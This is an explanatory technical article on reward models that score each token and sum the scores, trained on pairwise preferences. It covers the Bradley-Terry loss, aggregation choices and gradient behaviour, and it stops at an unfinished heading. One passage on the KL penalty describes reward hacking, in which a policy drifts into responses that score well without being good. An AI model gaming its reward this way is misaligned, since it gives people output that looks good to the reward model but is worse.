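# Reward models that sum per-token scores, and how they are trained on pairwise preferences

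## What is a token-level reward model?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a score meant to reflect how good the response is. Developers use these scores to train a language model, making high-scoring responses more likely. Most reward models give one score to the whole response, but a token-level reward model scores every token, the unit of text that a language model reads and writes (often a word or part of a word). The response's reward is usually the sum of these scores. Both kinds of model learn from the same data, which record only which of two whole responses someone preferred.

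A language model gives a probability to each possible next token, given all the tokens before it. Multiplying these probabilities along a text gives the probability of the text, and *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) defines a language model by this product. To get the probabilities, the network computes a long list of numbers, called the hidden state, at each position. In a model that writes from left to right, what the network computes at a token depends only on that token and the earlier ones (Nikulkov, 2026, *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*). A last layer converts the hidden state into probabilities for the next token. Replacing that layer with one that outputs a single number turns the language model into a reward model, which is how *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents* (2026)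 builds one.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning trains a system by letting it act and rewarding its actions. The rule that picks the actions is called the policy, which here is the language model. Nobody can write a formula for a good summary or a helpful answer, so reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) first learns the reward from people's judgements. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes RLHF as part of a larger set of training stages that now includes reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, but RLHF remains the main way to train on preferences.

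*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes the procedure in three steps, starting from a language model already trained on human-written summaries of Reddit posts.

1. Collect comparisons. They sampled summaries of each post from several sources, the current policy among them, and hired people to pick the better of two. Their published dataset holds 64,832 such choices.
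2. Fit a reward model that predicts which summary people will pick.
3. Train the policy to write summaries that the reward model scores highly. They used PPO (proximal policy optimization), a common reinforcement learning algorithm.

Ziegler and colleagues asked people to compare responses rather than score them numerically. In early experiments, people had struggled to give consistent fine-grained scores, and comparisons were almost as useful.

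In the third step the policy does not maximise the reward alone. Stiennon and colleagues subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting point:

total reward = R(x, y) − β · log[ π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ]

x is the prompt, y is the response, and R(x, y) is the reward model's output. The policy gives the response probability π(y|x), the starting model gives it π₀(y|x), and β sets the strength of the penalty. The log-ratio, averaged over the policy's own responses, is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The penalty discourages the policy from collapsing into a single kind of answer. It also keeps the policy's text close to the text the reward model was trained on. The reward model is only a fitted approximation, so a policy that drifts far enough from that text will produce responses that score well without being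 good, which is called reward hacking. In a test with an artificial reward for positive sentiment, Ziegler and colleagues found that the further they let the policy drift, the higher its reward and the less natural its text.

People preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter policy trained with this procedure to the human-written reference summaries 61% of the time. The figure was 43% for a model ten times the size that was trained only to imitate human examples.

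### The Bradley-Terry model

The second step needs a way to get from "people chose this one" to a number. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that each item i has a hidden strength p_i, greater than zero, and that the probability of a judge preferring i to j is i's share of the combined strength:

P(i preferred to j) = p_i / (p_i + p_j)

The judge may therefore choose the weaker item, and does so more often when the two are close. Real judges behave at least roughly like this. In the summary project, the researchers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, so a model in which the judge always chooses the better item would have been wrong.

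Lambert, in *Reward Modeling*, a chapter of the same book, derives the training loss from here. Strengths must be positive, while a network can output any number, so write p_i = e^(r_i), where r_i is the reward. Then divide the top and bottom of the fraction by e^(r_i):

P(i preferred to j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_i − r_j)) = σ(r_i − r_j)

The function σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The best-fitting reward model is the one that makes the recorded choices most probable. Taking logarithms and flipping the sign turns this into a quantity to minimise, the Bradley-Terry loss:

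loss = −log σ(R_chosen − R_rejected)

The loss depends only on the difference between the two responses' rewards, so the preference data don't determine where zero lies. If the chosen response gets reward 2 and the rejected one gets 1, the model gives a 73% probability to the choice people made, and the loss is 0.31. Rewards of 102 and 101 give the same probability and loss. Because both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, the data also don't determine whether a reward of 2 on one prompt is better than a reward of 1 on another. Stiennon and colleagues set the zero point by convention, shifting their rewards so that the reference summaries averaged 0, while *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents* reports reward differences.

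This freedom is harmless when the model outputs one number per response. It is less harmless when the model outputs one number per token.

### Scoring only the last token

The standard design is the last-token reward model. The network processes the prompt and response together and produces a hidden state at every position. A linear layer (a weighted sum of the hidden state's entries) then turns the hidden state at the final token, usually a special token that marks the end of the response, into the reward. The model uses the final position because its hidden state is the only one that can draw on the whole response. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), a textbook, describes the reward model as scoring complete outputs and giving no reward to intermediate steps.

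A user can apply the same linear layer at earlier positions, but the resulting scores are close to useless because the training loss never included them. Nikulkov tested this on several base models by having the reward model pick the better of two responses from only the first half of each. A standard reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B picked correctly 92.6% of the time from the full responses and 51.1% of the time from the halves, barely above chance. Part of that gap must come from the missing text. But other training methods, on the same data and the same base model, got between 71.7% and 84.7% from the halves, so most of the shortfall comes from the training. His two largest standard models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, got 60.1% from the halves.

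In the third step of RLHF, a last-token reward model gives the policy its entire reward at the final token. The KL penalty is spread over all the tokens, because the logarithm of a product of token probabilities is a sum. According to *Aligning Large Language Models via Fine-grained Supervision* (2024), the first token in standard PPO training receives −KL₁, the second −KL₂, and so on until the last, which receives R − KL_n. The 2026 textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes this as the usual arrangement.

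### Scoring every token

To give each token its own reward, it helps to describe writing as a sequence of decisions. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Preference-grounded Token-level Guidance for Language Model Fine-tuning*, use the standard vocabulary of reinforcement learning. The state s_t is everything on the page at step t: the prompt plus the tokens written so far. The action a_t is the next token. Appending a_t to s_t gives the next state, with no element of chance, so the only randomness lies in the policy's choice of token. A token-level reward model scores each decision in its context,

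r_t = r(s_t, a_t)

and the response reward is the sum of the token scores over the T tokens of the response:

R(x, y) = r_0 + r_1 + … + r_(T−1) = Σ r_t

This sum goes into the Bradley-Terry loss in place of the single number. No other part of the loss changes.

The change to the network can be just as small. The hidden state at a token already reflects that token (a_t) and everything before it (s_t), so it is enough to apply the linear layer at every token of the response and add up the results.

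Suppose the prompt "What is the capital of Australia?" has two responses, "It is Canberra." and "It is Sydney.", and each word and full stop is one token. Suppose also that the token scores are 0.1, 0.0, 1.4 and 0.2 for the first response and 0.1, 0.0, −0.9 and 0.1 for the second. The totals are 1.7 and −0.7, and the difference of 2.4 gives a 92% probability that people prefer the first. "It is" gets the same scores in both responses because the states and actions are identical up to that point, so these scores cancel in the difference. The two full stops are the same token but have different scores because they follow different text.

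Summing the token scores is a modelling assumption. *TIS-DPO* (2024) states it as a condition of its theorem and allows a discount factor that gives later tokens less weight, while *TGDPO* (2025) uses the plain sum. Token scores can also be combined in other ways. For example, *Aligning Large Language Models via Fine-grained Supervision* averages them.

Several related models with easily confused names also output a number at each token, but they don't add these numbers up to get the response's reward. An outcome reward model, in Lambert's classification, predicts at each token the probability that the final answer is correct, and learns from labels of right and wrong. A process reward model learns from labels on individual reasoning steps. A value function predicts how much reward is still to come. *TokenRatio* (2026) uses "token-level Bradley-Terry" to mean a pairwise comparison at every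 step between the next token of the preferred response and the next token of the other, whereas the summed model compares the two responses' total scores once.

### Where the sum comes from

The sum is older than RLHF on language models. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained simulated robots and Atari game players without giving them the true reward. Contractors watched two clips of behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and picked the one in which better things happened. The reward model r̂ scored every timestep from what the agent observed, o_t, and what it did, a_t. For clips A and B the predicted preference was

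P(A preferred to B) = exp(Σ_A r̂(o_t, a_t)) / [ exp(Σ_A r̂(o_t, a_t)) + exp(Σ_B r̂(o_t, a_t)) ]

where Σ_A adds up the timesteps of clip A and Σ_B those of clip B. This is the Bradley-Terry model with e to the summed reward as each clip's strength. They made one correction to it, assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time. Bradley-Terry implies that mistakes vanish as the gap in reward grows, and human raters slip now and then even on easy pairs.

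Summing was the obvious choice in this setting because reinforcement learning already defines an agent's goal as a sum of rewards over time. That sum is usually discounted, so that later rewards count for less, but Christiano and colleagues left discounting out when they fitted the reward model. They say in a footnote that this could be read as modelling a human who does not care when in the clip things happen, and that a discount would also have been reasonable. The plain sum over tokens also weights every position equally, so a point of reward in the first sentence counts as much as a point in the last.

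The two clips had the same length, so the sum could not favour one for being longer. The formal definition gives both clips k steps, and the experiments used clips of 25 timesteps for Atari and 1.5 seconds for the robots, which is between 15 and 60 timesteps depending on the task. Adding 0.1 to the reward of every timestep would raise both Atari totals by 2.5 and leave every prediction unchanged, so Christiano and colleagues describe the position of the rewards as underdetermined and normalise it away. Text responses can differ in length, so adding a constant to every token's reward can change the prediction. An extra 0.1 per token adds 2 to a response of 20 tokens and 20 to a response of 200.

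The experiments are also some evidence that labels on totals can produce useful rewards for the parts. With 700 human comparisons per task, the robots did nearly as well as they did with the true reward. With 1,400 simulated comparisons, they did slightly better than with the true reward. The paper suggests this may be because the learned reward gave credit to behaviour that typically comes before success. But the true rewards on these tasks were simple functions of positions and speeds, and each label covered a few dozen timesteps at most. A label on a response of several hundred tokens gives much less information about each part. Christiano and colleagues had already seen a version of this problem when they found that longer clips gave more information per clip but less per frame.

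### One judgement, many tokens

Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to language models two years later, but dropped the sum. Their reward model gave the whole text one score, computed as a linear function of the network's final output, and later work mostly did the same. Lambert describes standard RLHF as treating the entire response as a single action.

Yang and colleagues object that this leaves a "granularity mismatch". People judge whole responses, while a language model generates one token at a time and its training adjusts the probabilities of individual tokens. A reward that arrives only at the end does not identify which of several hundred token choices led to it. They liken this to the delayed-feedback problem in reinforcement learning, where such rewards make the training signal noisier and increase the number of samples needed. They therefore return to learning a reward for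 every step. The classical way to combine these rewards is to sum them, though Yang and colleagues doubt that this suits text.

People could label each token directly, but that would be slow, and it is hard to say what the right label for "is" would be. A summed reward model is meant to do the credit assignment (working out which tokens are responsible for the reward) using the comparisons that developers already collect. The hope, as *Extreme Region Policy Distillation* (2026) states it, is that a reward at each token lets a training algorithm extract much more information from every response the policy writes. The risk is that each comparison constrains only the difference between two totals, so a model can get the totals right even if its individual token scores mean little. Yang and colleagues warned that if the scores tend to be positive, a longer response gets a higher total simply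 because it has more tokens.

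## How does a sum differ from a last-token score, an average or a maximum?

The aggregation is the rule that turns the token scores r_t into a response reward R, and the sum is one option. In the table below, T is the number of tokens in the response.

| Aggregation | Response reward R | Effect of adding one more token |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | Σ r_t | R changes by the new token's score |
| Average | (1/T) Σ r_t | R rises only if the new token scores above the current average |
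| Soft maximum | τ log Σ exp(r_t/τ) | R always rises |
| Soft minimum | −τ log Σ exp(−r_t/τ) | R always falls |
| Attention-weighted sum | Σ a_t r_t, with positive weights a_t that add up to 1 | R moves towards the new token's score, further if its weight is large |
| Last token | r_(T−1) | The model scores the whole response again at the new last token |

The soft maximum and soft minimum are smooth versions of the highest and lowest token scores, and the temperature τ sets how smooth they are. When τ is close to 0, the soft maximum is close to the highest score. When τ is large compared with the spread of the scores, the soft maximum is roughly the average plus a length bonus of τ log T, and the soft minimum is roughly the average minus a length penalty of the same size (log is the natural logarithm). In the attention-weighted sum, the network computes the weights as well as the scores,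 so it can learn to ignore most of the tokens.

Even for very short answers, it matters whether the model uses a sum, which rewards the total score, or an average, which rewards a high proportion of good tokens. "It is Canberra.", with token scores of 0.1, 0.0, 1.4 and 0.2, has a sum of 1.7 and an average of about 0.43. If the answer is shortened to "Canberra." and the two remaining tokens keep their scores, the sum falls slightly to 1.6, while the average nearly doubles to 0.8.

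### A worked example

Suppose a four-token response has token scores 0.5, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2, a six-token response has scores 0.2, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.4, and people prefer the four-token response. The last column gives the probability that the Bradley-Terry model assigns to that preference.

| Aggregation | Chosen response | Rejected response | Probability of the actual choice |
|---|---|---|---|
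| Sum | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.45 |
| Average | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.51 |
| Maximum | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.52 |
| Soft maximum, τ = 2 | 3.03 | 3.79 | 0.32 |
| Soft minimum, τ = 2 | −2.53 | −3.39 | 0.70 |

The sum ranks the pair incorrectly because the longer response has more small positive scores. The average and the maximum rank it correctly, but by small margins. The soft maximum ranks the pair differently from the true maximum because most of its value at this temperature comes from the length bonus τ log T, which is 2.77 for four tokens and 3.58 for six.

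Developers choose the aggregation rule before training, and the network learns token scores that fit the labels under that rule, so the scores would differ from rule to rule. Training a summed model on this pair could lower the token scores of the longer response, below zero if necessary, until the shorter response had the higher total. The example therefore shows how each rule combines a given set of scores, but not how accurate each model would be after training.

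The rules also produce numbers on different scales. If two responses have 500 tokens each, and every token in the first scores 0.01 more than its counterpart in the second, the sums differ by 5, which gives the first response a 99.3% chance of being preferred. That chance is only 50.25% with averages, which differ by 0.01. An averaging model needs much larger token scores to produce the same probability, unless its developers multiply the average by some typical length.

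### How the sum relates to mean pooling and the last token

Many reward models average hidden states instead of scores. They take the mean of the hidden states h_t over the tokens, which is known as mean pooling, and score the result once. If the output layer is linear, so that r_t = w·h_t + b for some weights w and constant b, this gives the same number as averaging the token scores:

w·[(1/T) Σ h_t] + b = (1/T) Σ (w·h_t + b) = (1/T) Σ r_t

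A summed score equals the average token score multiplied by the response's length, T. If two responses have the same length, both averages are multiplied by the same T, so the sum and the average rank the responses the same way when computed from the same token scores. The two rankings can differ only when the lengths differ.

The same algebra works for attention pooling. Applying a linear layer to a weighted average of the hidden states, with attention weights a_t that add up to 1, gives Σ a_t r_t, where r_t is the layer's score for token t. This equality generally fails when the output layer is a small multi-layer network, because a nonlinear function of an average usually differs from the average of the function's values. Several recent reward models have such a layer, so their mean pooling is similar to, but not the same as, averaging token scores.

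The relation between the sum and the last-token score is of another kind. The hidden state at the final token can draw on the entire response, so a summed model can compute at that position whatever a last-token model would compute there, and output zero everywhere else:

R = 0 + 0 + … + 0 + r_(T−1)

A sufficiently flexible summed model can represent any last-token model by giving every token except the last a score of zero. The end-of-response token makes the last position easy to recognise. The reverse is roughly true, since a large enough network could compute the token scores internally and add them up at the final position.

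Training tends to find different solutions for summed and last-token models. The last-token loss uses only the final output, while the summed loss uses the output at every position. To behave like a last-token model, a summed model would have to learn to output zero at hundreds of positions, and nothing in the Bradley-Terry loss encourages this. If the hidden state at an ordinary word already helps to predict which response people chose, training will tend to put some of the reward on that word. This could help by giving the model many positions to learn from, but it could also hurt, because most of those positions come before the model has seen how the response ends.

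The argument assumes that token scores can take any value. If they must lie between 0 and 1, a reward on the last token alone can separate two responses by at most 1, so the model can't assign more than a 73% probability to either being preferred. It also can't use negative scores to offset the contribution of extra tokens. The best-known comparison of aggregations used this restriction.

### An early controlled comparison

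Yang and colleagues compared the sum, average, soft maximum and soft minimum in 2023. They trained models to summarise news articles from the standard datasets CNN/DailyMail and XSum, using T5-small, a small language model, as both the summariser and the reward model. They simulated human preferences by sampling three summaries of each article and ranking them with Meteor, an automatic measure of how well a summary matches a reference summary. They then trained the reward model on these rankings with a loss that extends Bradley-Terry from two responses to several. The reward model gave each token a score between 0 and 1. To keep the scales comparable with the sum, they multiplied the average, soft maximum and soft minimum by C, the mean length of the sampled summaries. They used a temperature of 2 for the soft maximum and soft minimum.

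They then evaluated the trained summariser with ROUGE, so that training and testing used different automatic metrics. ROUGE-1 measures how many single words a summary shares with the reference. The table gives means over three runs, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Training method | CNN/DailyMail, ROUGE-1 | XSum, ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 40.94 (0.02) | 33.62 (0.03) |
| Soft minimum | 40.78 (0.06) | 33.57 (0.02) |
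| Sum | 40.70 (0.06) | 33.27 (0.09) |
| Soft maximum | 39.98 (0.08) | 32.50 (0.14) |
| Ordinary supervised training, no reward model | 38.88 (0.02) | 31.79 (0.02) |

The four aggregations ranked in the same order on ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L, which measure overlap in word pairs and in longer sequences. The average beat the sum by 0.24 points on one dataset and 0.35 on the other. These gaps are small but probably real, since they are several times the variation between runs. The sum beat ordinary supervised training by 1.8 and 1.5 points. On this evidence, using token scores at all mattered much more than choosing between a sum and an average.

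It matters, too, what the scores were for. The summariser did not write summaries and collect reward for them, as a policy does in RLHF. It learned to imitate the reference summaries, and the token scores set how much each reference token counted:

w_t = r_t / Σ r_t

Dividing by the total removes the advantage that a sum gives longer texts, so the summariser could not gain by writing more. The experiment therefore tests whether each aggregation leads to useful relative scores within a summary. It is weak evidence about what happens when a policy maximises a summed reward.

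Yang and colleagues attribute the results to length and the nature of the task. They argue that unequal lengths interfere with the training of a summed model, and that the soft minimum avoids this problem and reflects the overall quality of the text. They consider the soft maximum unsuitable because a few keywords can hardly identify a good summary. But the soft minimum and soft maximum also depend on length. With scores between 0 and 1 and a temperature of 2, the soft maximum is close to the average plus 2 log T, and the soft minimum is close to the average minus 2 log T. After multiplication by C, one extra token in a summary of typical length adds about 2 to the soft maximum and takes about 2 from the soft minimum, while it adds at most 1 to the sum. The soft maximum's poor result may be due as much to this length bonus as to its reliance on keywords.

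A second experiment removes length from the comparison. The policy wrote prompts that steer another language model to classify texts, and every prompt had exactly five tokens, so the sum and the average are equivalent. The classification accuracies, again with standard deviations, were as follows.

| Aggregation | SST-2 (film reviews) | Yelp (business reviews) | AG News (news topics) |
|---|---|---|---|
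| Sum or average | 92.6 (1.7) | 94.7 (0.6) | 82.8 (1.5) |
| Soft minimum | 91.9 (1.8) | 94.4 (0.8) | 82.4 (1.1) |
| Soft maximum | 91.2 (2.5) | 94.8 (0.5) | 83.3 (1.4) |

Yang and colleagues had expected the maximum to suit this task, since one key token in a prompt may matter more than several mediocre ones. Good prompts for sorting news did often contain a word such as "Category". But the soft maximum's advantage on two of the three datasets is well within the variation between runs. At the temperature used, τ = 2, the soft maximum is also closer to an average than to a true maximum. If one of five tokens scores 1 and the other four score 0, the average is 0.20, the true maximum is 1, and the soft maximum without its length bonus is 0.24. Yang and colleagues report that their method is generally robust to the temperature, but the experiment at τ = 2 could hardly have revealed a large benefit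 from picking out key tokens.

### Why later systems average or weight the tokens

Three later systems moved away from the plain sum, for different reasons or for none that they state.

*Aligning Large Language Models via Fine-grained Supervision* does not explain why it averages its token scores, and its training data make averaging a slightly odd choice. Claude 2 edited the worse response in each pair as lightly as possible, and the edited version became the preferred response, so most of the text in a pair is identical. The paper's aim is for the unchanged tokens to keep their rewards, so that the training concentrates on the edits. If U is the set of unchanged tokens, and the two versions have lengths T₁ and T₂, the unchanged tokens contribute

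(1/T₁ − 1/T₂) Σ_U r_t

to the difference between the averages. This is zero for any scores only if the lengths are equal. Suppose an edit inserts ten tokens into a response of 50, and the original tokens have a total score of 20. Their contribution to the average falls from 0.40 to 0.33, which counts against the edited version even though nothing about those tokens has changed. Under a sum they contribute 20 to both versions and cancel at any length. The cancellation is only approximate in practice, because the tokens after an edit have a new context.

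The averaged scores gave little visible advantage over one score per response. With the same edited data, a policy trained on token-level rewards won 51.6% of comparisons with a reference model, and one trained on response-level rewards won 51.2%. The margin of error on each figure was 1.8 points.

Zhang, Hong and Yu (2025), in *Streaming Looking Ahead with Token-level Self-reward*, have a better reason to average, although they do not test the alternatives. Their model scores text as it generates it, so that it can try several continuations and keep the most promising one. Each token's score estimates the reward that the complete response will get, based on the text so far. If a response deserves a reward of 2 and all 100 token scores are correct, the average is 2, but the sum is 200 because it counts the same reward 100 times. A sum would make sense if each score were instead that token's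 own contribution to the reward.

Attention-weighted aggregation comes into its own when some parts of a response matter more than others. *Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference* (2025) divides a response into sentences and places a special token at the end of each. The model outputs a value V_k at the end of sentence k, and the sentence's score is the change in that value, V_k − V_(k−1). An attention mechanism then weights the sentence scores and adds them up:

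R = Σ a_k (V_k − V_(k−1))

The weights are essential to this design. If they were all 1, every intermediate value would appear once with a plus and once with a minus, and only the ends would remain:

(V_1 − V_0) + (V_2 − V_1) + … + (V_n − V_(n−1)) = V_n − V_0

V_0 depends only on the prompt, which both responses in a pair share, so it cancels in the comparison and leaves an ordinary response-level reward model, in which the response is scored at its end. The paper left one candidate aggregation out of its training experiments because it would have reduced to a response-level model in this way. Of the aggregations it tested, the attention-weighted version led to the policy with the best overall win rates, both with and without a length correction. A version without the special tokens beat the response-level and token-level baselines more than half the time, but lost more often than not to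 the version with them.

A summed model can reproduce a last-token model by outputting zero at every token before the last and the full score at the last. It can also output, at each token, the change in a running estimate of the score. The intermediate estimates cancel, so the changes add up to the final estimate.

### Tests against the last-token score

Several recent experiments have compared last-token scoring with mean pooling on the same model and data, and the results were close. *AdaJudge* (Miao, Liang and Du, 2026) trained reward models on about 40,500 human-labelled pairs and tested them on RM-Bench, where a reward model has to pick the better of two responses. Last-token scoring did better with the base model Phi-3.5-mini (58.0% against 54.7%), mean pooling did better with Qwen3-4B (69.4% against 67.6%), and the two tied at 67.3% with Qwen3-8B. On JudgeBench, mean pooling did better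 with all three base models, by 0.3 to 1.7 points. *You Only Judge Once* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested a model that reads all the candidate responses in one pass. Across six image and video benchmarks, its average accuracy was 64.8% with last-token scoring and 64.6% with mean pooling.

Miao and colleagues suggest that the last token should do well where the evidence comes at the end, as with the final answer to a maths problem, and the mean should do well where it is spread out, as with safety. Their Qwen3-4B results on safety fit this account, since mean pooling scored 85.8% and the last token 80.8%. But when they added a few layers between the base model and the pooling step, the order on safety reversed, with the mean at 77.0% and the last token at 84.7%. In maths, the mean moved ahead by three points. They attribute the change in maths to the extra layers, which may spread local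 evidence across the whole sequence. If so, the best pooling method depends on the network beneath it as much as on the task. Attention pooling over the same extra layers scored 69.5% overall, against 67.4% for the mean, and a learned mixture of all three methods scored 70.8%.

*Efficient Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Preference Re-ranking* (2025) used a reward model to choose the best of several sampled responses, and found that averaging the reward across tokens did worse than reading it at the last token on seven of eight safety measures. On one Salad-Bench measure, where lower is better, the base model had a rate of 35.2%. Selecting by the last token lowered this to 17.7%, while selecting by the average raised it to 43.4%. The paper suggests that averaging may bring in too much irrelevant information. It treats the two methods as ways of extracting a reward signal. If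 the scoring layer was trained on the last token alone, the average would be expected to do poorly, because scores at earlier positions would be close to meaningless.

None of these experiments includes a sum. *Pool Me Wisely* (2025) compares last-token, average, sum and maximum pooling on the same language models, but for predicting the next word of a story, not for scoring responses. Last-token pooling did best by a wide margin. With Llama 3 8B, it scored 90.6%, compared with 56.0% for the average and 42.7% for the sum. This is to be expected, because the final position's hidden state was originally trained for this task.

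For reward models, the sentence-level paper comes closest to a direct test. It trained three kinds of model on the same data with the same settings. On RewardBench, another benchmark of paired responses, the response-level model averaged 78.00%, the token-level model 76.37% and the sentence-level model 80.72%. The token-level baseline follows the method of Yang and colleagues, which the paper describes as summing the token scores, but the paper does not say how it aggregated the baseline's scores. If the baseline used a plain sum, this lowered accuracy by 1.6 points compared with the standard response-level design. A flexible summed model can represent any last-token model, so such a drop would have to come from the solution that training found, unless the baseline also kept its scores between 0 and 1. No paper from 2025 or 2026 appears to have trained a summed and a last-token reward model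 on the same preferences with only the aggregation changed.

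## What does one preference label teach each token?

Gradient descent trains a reward model by moving each adjustable number a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. The derivative of the Bradley-Terry loss therefore gives the effect of one label on each token score. Let D be the gap R_chosen − R_rejected, and let p = σ(D) be the probability that the model gives to the recorded choice. The loss is −log σ(D), and

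dL/dD = −(1 − p)

The loss falls as D rises, and it falls fastest when the model is most wrong. Under a sum, adding 0.1 to any token score in the chosen response adds 0.1 to D, and adding 0.1 to any token score in the rejected response takes 0.1 from D. So for every token

∂L/∂r_t = −(1 − p) in the chosen response, and +(1 − p) in the rejected one.

If the scores could change independently, one training step would raise the score of every token in the chosen response by 1 − p times the learning rate, and lower the score of every token in the rejected response by the same amount. For "It is Canberra." and "It is Sydney.", with totals of 1.7 and −0.7, p is 0.92, so the scores of "Canberra" and the full stop after it would both rise by 0.08 times the learning rate.

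Other aggregations divide the push differently.

| Aggregation | Push on each token of a chosen response with T tokens |
|---|---|
| Sum | 1 − p |
| Average | (1 − p)/T |
| Soft maximum | (1 − p) times the token's share of Σ exp(r_t/τ) |
| Last token only | 1 − p at the last token, 0 elsewhere |

The soft maximum gives more of the push to tokens that already score highly, but when all the scores start out equal, it also splits the push evenly. In a last-token model, the label acts directly only on the final position's score. It reaches earlier tokens through attention, which lets the network draw on earlier positions when it computes a hidden state. Training changes how the final hidden state uses "Canberra" without using a score at "Canberra" itself. A summed model also has this indirect route, because each of its hidden states draws on the tokens before it.

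### How tokens come to have different scores

A single label singles out no token, so any differences must come from elsewhere. They come from the fact that the network does not store a separate number for each token of each response. The same weights produce all the scores. With a linear output layer, r_t = w·h_t + b, the push on the weights w is

(1 − p) × (Σ_chosen h_t − Σ_rejected h_t)

Terms that appear in both sums cancel. In the Canberra example, "It is" drops out, so the label acts only on the difference between the scores of "Canberra." and "Sydney." The label pushes the constant b by (1 − p) times the difference in length, which is zero only if the responses are equally long. If the model instead averages the token scores or uses only the last one, the label does not push b.

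The simplest model with shared parameters has one learned score per word, whatever the context. Suppose all the scores start at zero, the learning rate is 1, and there are two pairs:

- Pair 1: people prefer "yes sure" to "no sure".
- Pair 2: people prefer "yes thanks" to "yes".

Every response has a reward of zero at first, so p is 0.5 for both pairs. The table adds up the two pairs' pushes.

| Word | Sum: pair 1 | Sum: pair 2 | Sum: total | Average: pair 1 | Average: pair 2 | Average: total |
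|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | +0.5 | +0.5 − 0.5 = 0 | +0.5 | +0.25 | +0.25 − 0.5 = −0.25 | 0 |
| no | −0.5 | none | −0.5 | −0.25 | none | −0.25 |
| sure | +0.5 − 0.5 = 0 | none | 0 | +0.25 − 0.25 = 0 | none | 0 |
| thanks | none | +0.5 | +0.5 | none | +0.25 | +0.25 |

"Sure" appears in both responses of pair 1, so its score cancels. The scores of "yes" and "no" move apart, as they should. Under the sum, "thanks" gains as much as "yes", but any extra word in the preferred response would have gained the same amount. An average ranks "yes thanks" above "yes" only if "thanks" scores higher than "yes", so pair 2 lowers the score of "yes" in the averaged model.

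This toy model is logistic regression on word counts. Under a sum, the gap D depends only on how many more times each word appears in one response than in the other. Over a whole dataset, the first step changes a word's score by half the difference between its count in chosen responses and its count in rejected ones. If "thanks" appeared equally often in both, its score would not change. Later steps weight the pairs unequally. After the step above, the summed model gives the two recorded choices probabilities of 0.73 and 0.62, so pair 1 now has a weight of 0.27 and pair 2 has a weight of 0.38.

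A language model's hidden states depend on context, so "thanks" after a rude answer can have a different score from "thanks" after a polite one. Through the output layer, a label changes the score of a token in some other response in proportion to the overlap between that token's hidden state h′ and the difference of sums above:

change in r′ = η (1 − p) h′·(Σ_chosen h_t − Σ_rejected h_t)

where η is the learning rate. Tokens with similar hidden states rise and fall together, for good reasons or bad ones. The credit assignment in a summed model is therefore statistical. It depends on having enough pairs in which the important tokens vary and the unimportant ones don't vary along with them.

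### Large gaps, initialisation and masking

The updates to individual token scores add up quickly. Suppose two responses have 300 tokens each, with no tokens in common. Suppose also that all the scores start at zero and change independently, and that the learning rate is 0.01. One step changes D as follows.

| Aggregation | D after one step | Probability of the recorded choice |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 3 | 0.953 |
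| Last token only | 0.01 | 0.502 |
| Average | 0.00003 | 0.500 |

For a 300-token response, one training step changes a summed score 90,000 (300²) times as much as it changes an averaged score. One factor of 300 comes from the larger gradient on each token's score, and the other comes from adding the scores instead of averaging them. Optimisers such as Adam, which keep the size of each step roughly constant, remove the first factor but not the second.

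The loss saturates as D grows. The push on each token is 0.007 at D = 5 and 0.00005 at D = 10, so the pair no longer has much effect on training. If the model ranks a pair wrongly by the same margin, the push on every token is close to its maximum of 1. Yang and colleagues give an example in which every token scores 1 and the two responses have 5 and 15 tokens, so their sums differ by 10. The model learns almost nothing from this pair if people preferred the longer response, but the push is close to its maximum if they preferred the shorter one.

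The correct gap is usually much smaller than this. If three in four people would choose the same response, the best-fitting gap is log 3, or about 1.1. Over 300 tokens, that is an average advantage of less than 0.004 per token. A summed model can therefore match ordinary human disagreement only if its per-token scores are tiny or its positive and negative scores nearly cancel.

Starting the output layer at or near zero helps. Every reward is then about zero, every p is about 0.5, and the loss starts at about log 2, or 0.69. If a random output layer instead gave unrelated token scores with a standard deviation of 1, the gap between the rewards of two 300-token responses would have a standard deviation of about 24, and the average loss would start near 10. The first training steps would go toward undoing this noise. These figures are rough because real token scores are correlated. An offset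 shared by all the tokens can widen the gap further when the responses differ in length.

Developers can also divide the sum by a constant C, such as the typical response length. This cuts each push to (1 − p)/C. It does not change how a given set of token scores ranks the responses, whereas dividing each sum by its own response's length can. Yang and colleagues instead multiply the average by C, which makes the push (1 − p)C/T. With responses of 50 and 100 tokens, C is 75, so tokens in the short response get 1.5 times the push they would get under a sum, and tokens in the long one get 0.75 times. None of these choices stops the score gaps from growing over a long training run, because if some set of scores ranks every training pair correctly, doubling the scores always lowers the loss. Lambert reports that developers most often train reward models for a single pass over the data, to avoid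 overfitting.

The sum should include only the response's tokens. Including the prompt wouldn't change the loss for a plain sum, because a left-to-right network gives the prompt tokens the same scores in both sequences, so they cancel. It would change the loss for an average, because a long prompt dilutes the scores of both responses, by different amounts if their lengths differ.

Padding is a greater risk. Software that processes several sequences at once fills the shorter ones with a meaningless padding token. If the chosen response has 300 tokens and the rejected one has 200, a sum over every position includes 100 padding tokens on the rejected side, and training lowers each of their scores. The model could then rank such pairs by the amount of padding. Lambert's example code for a last-token model uses a mask, a list of ones and zeros that marks the real tokens, to find the last real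 token. A summed model needs to multiply its scores by such a mask before adding them.

### Ranking more than two responses

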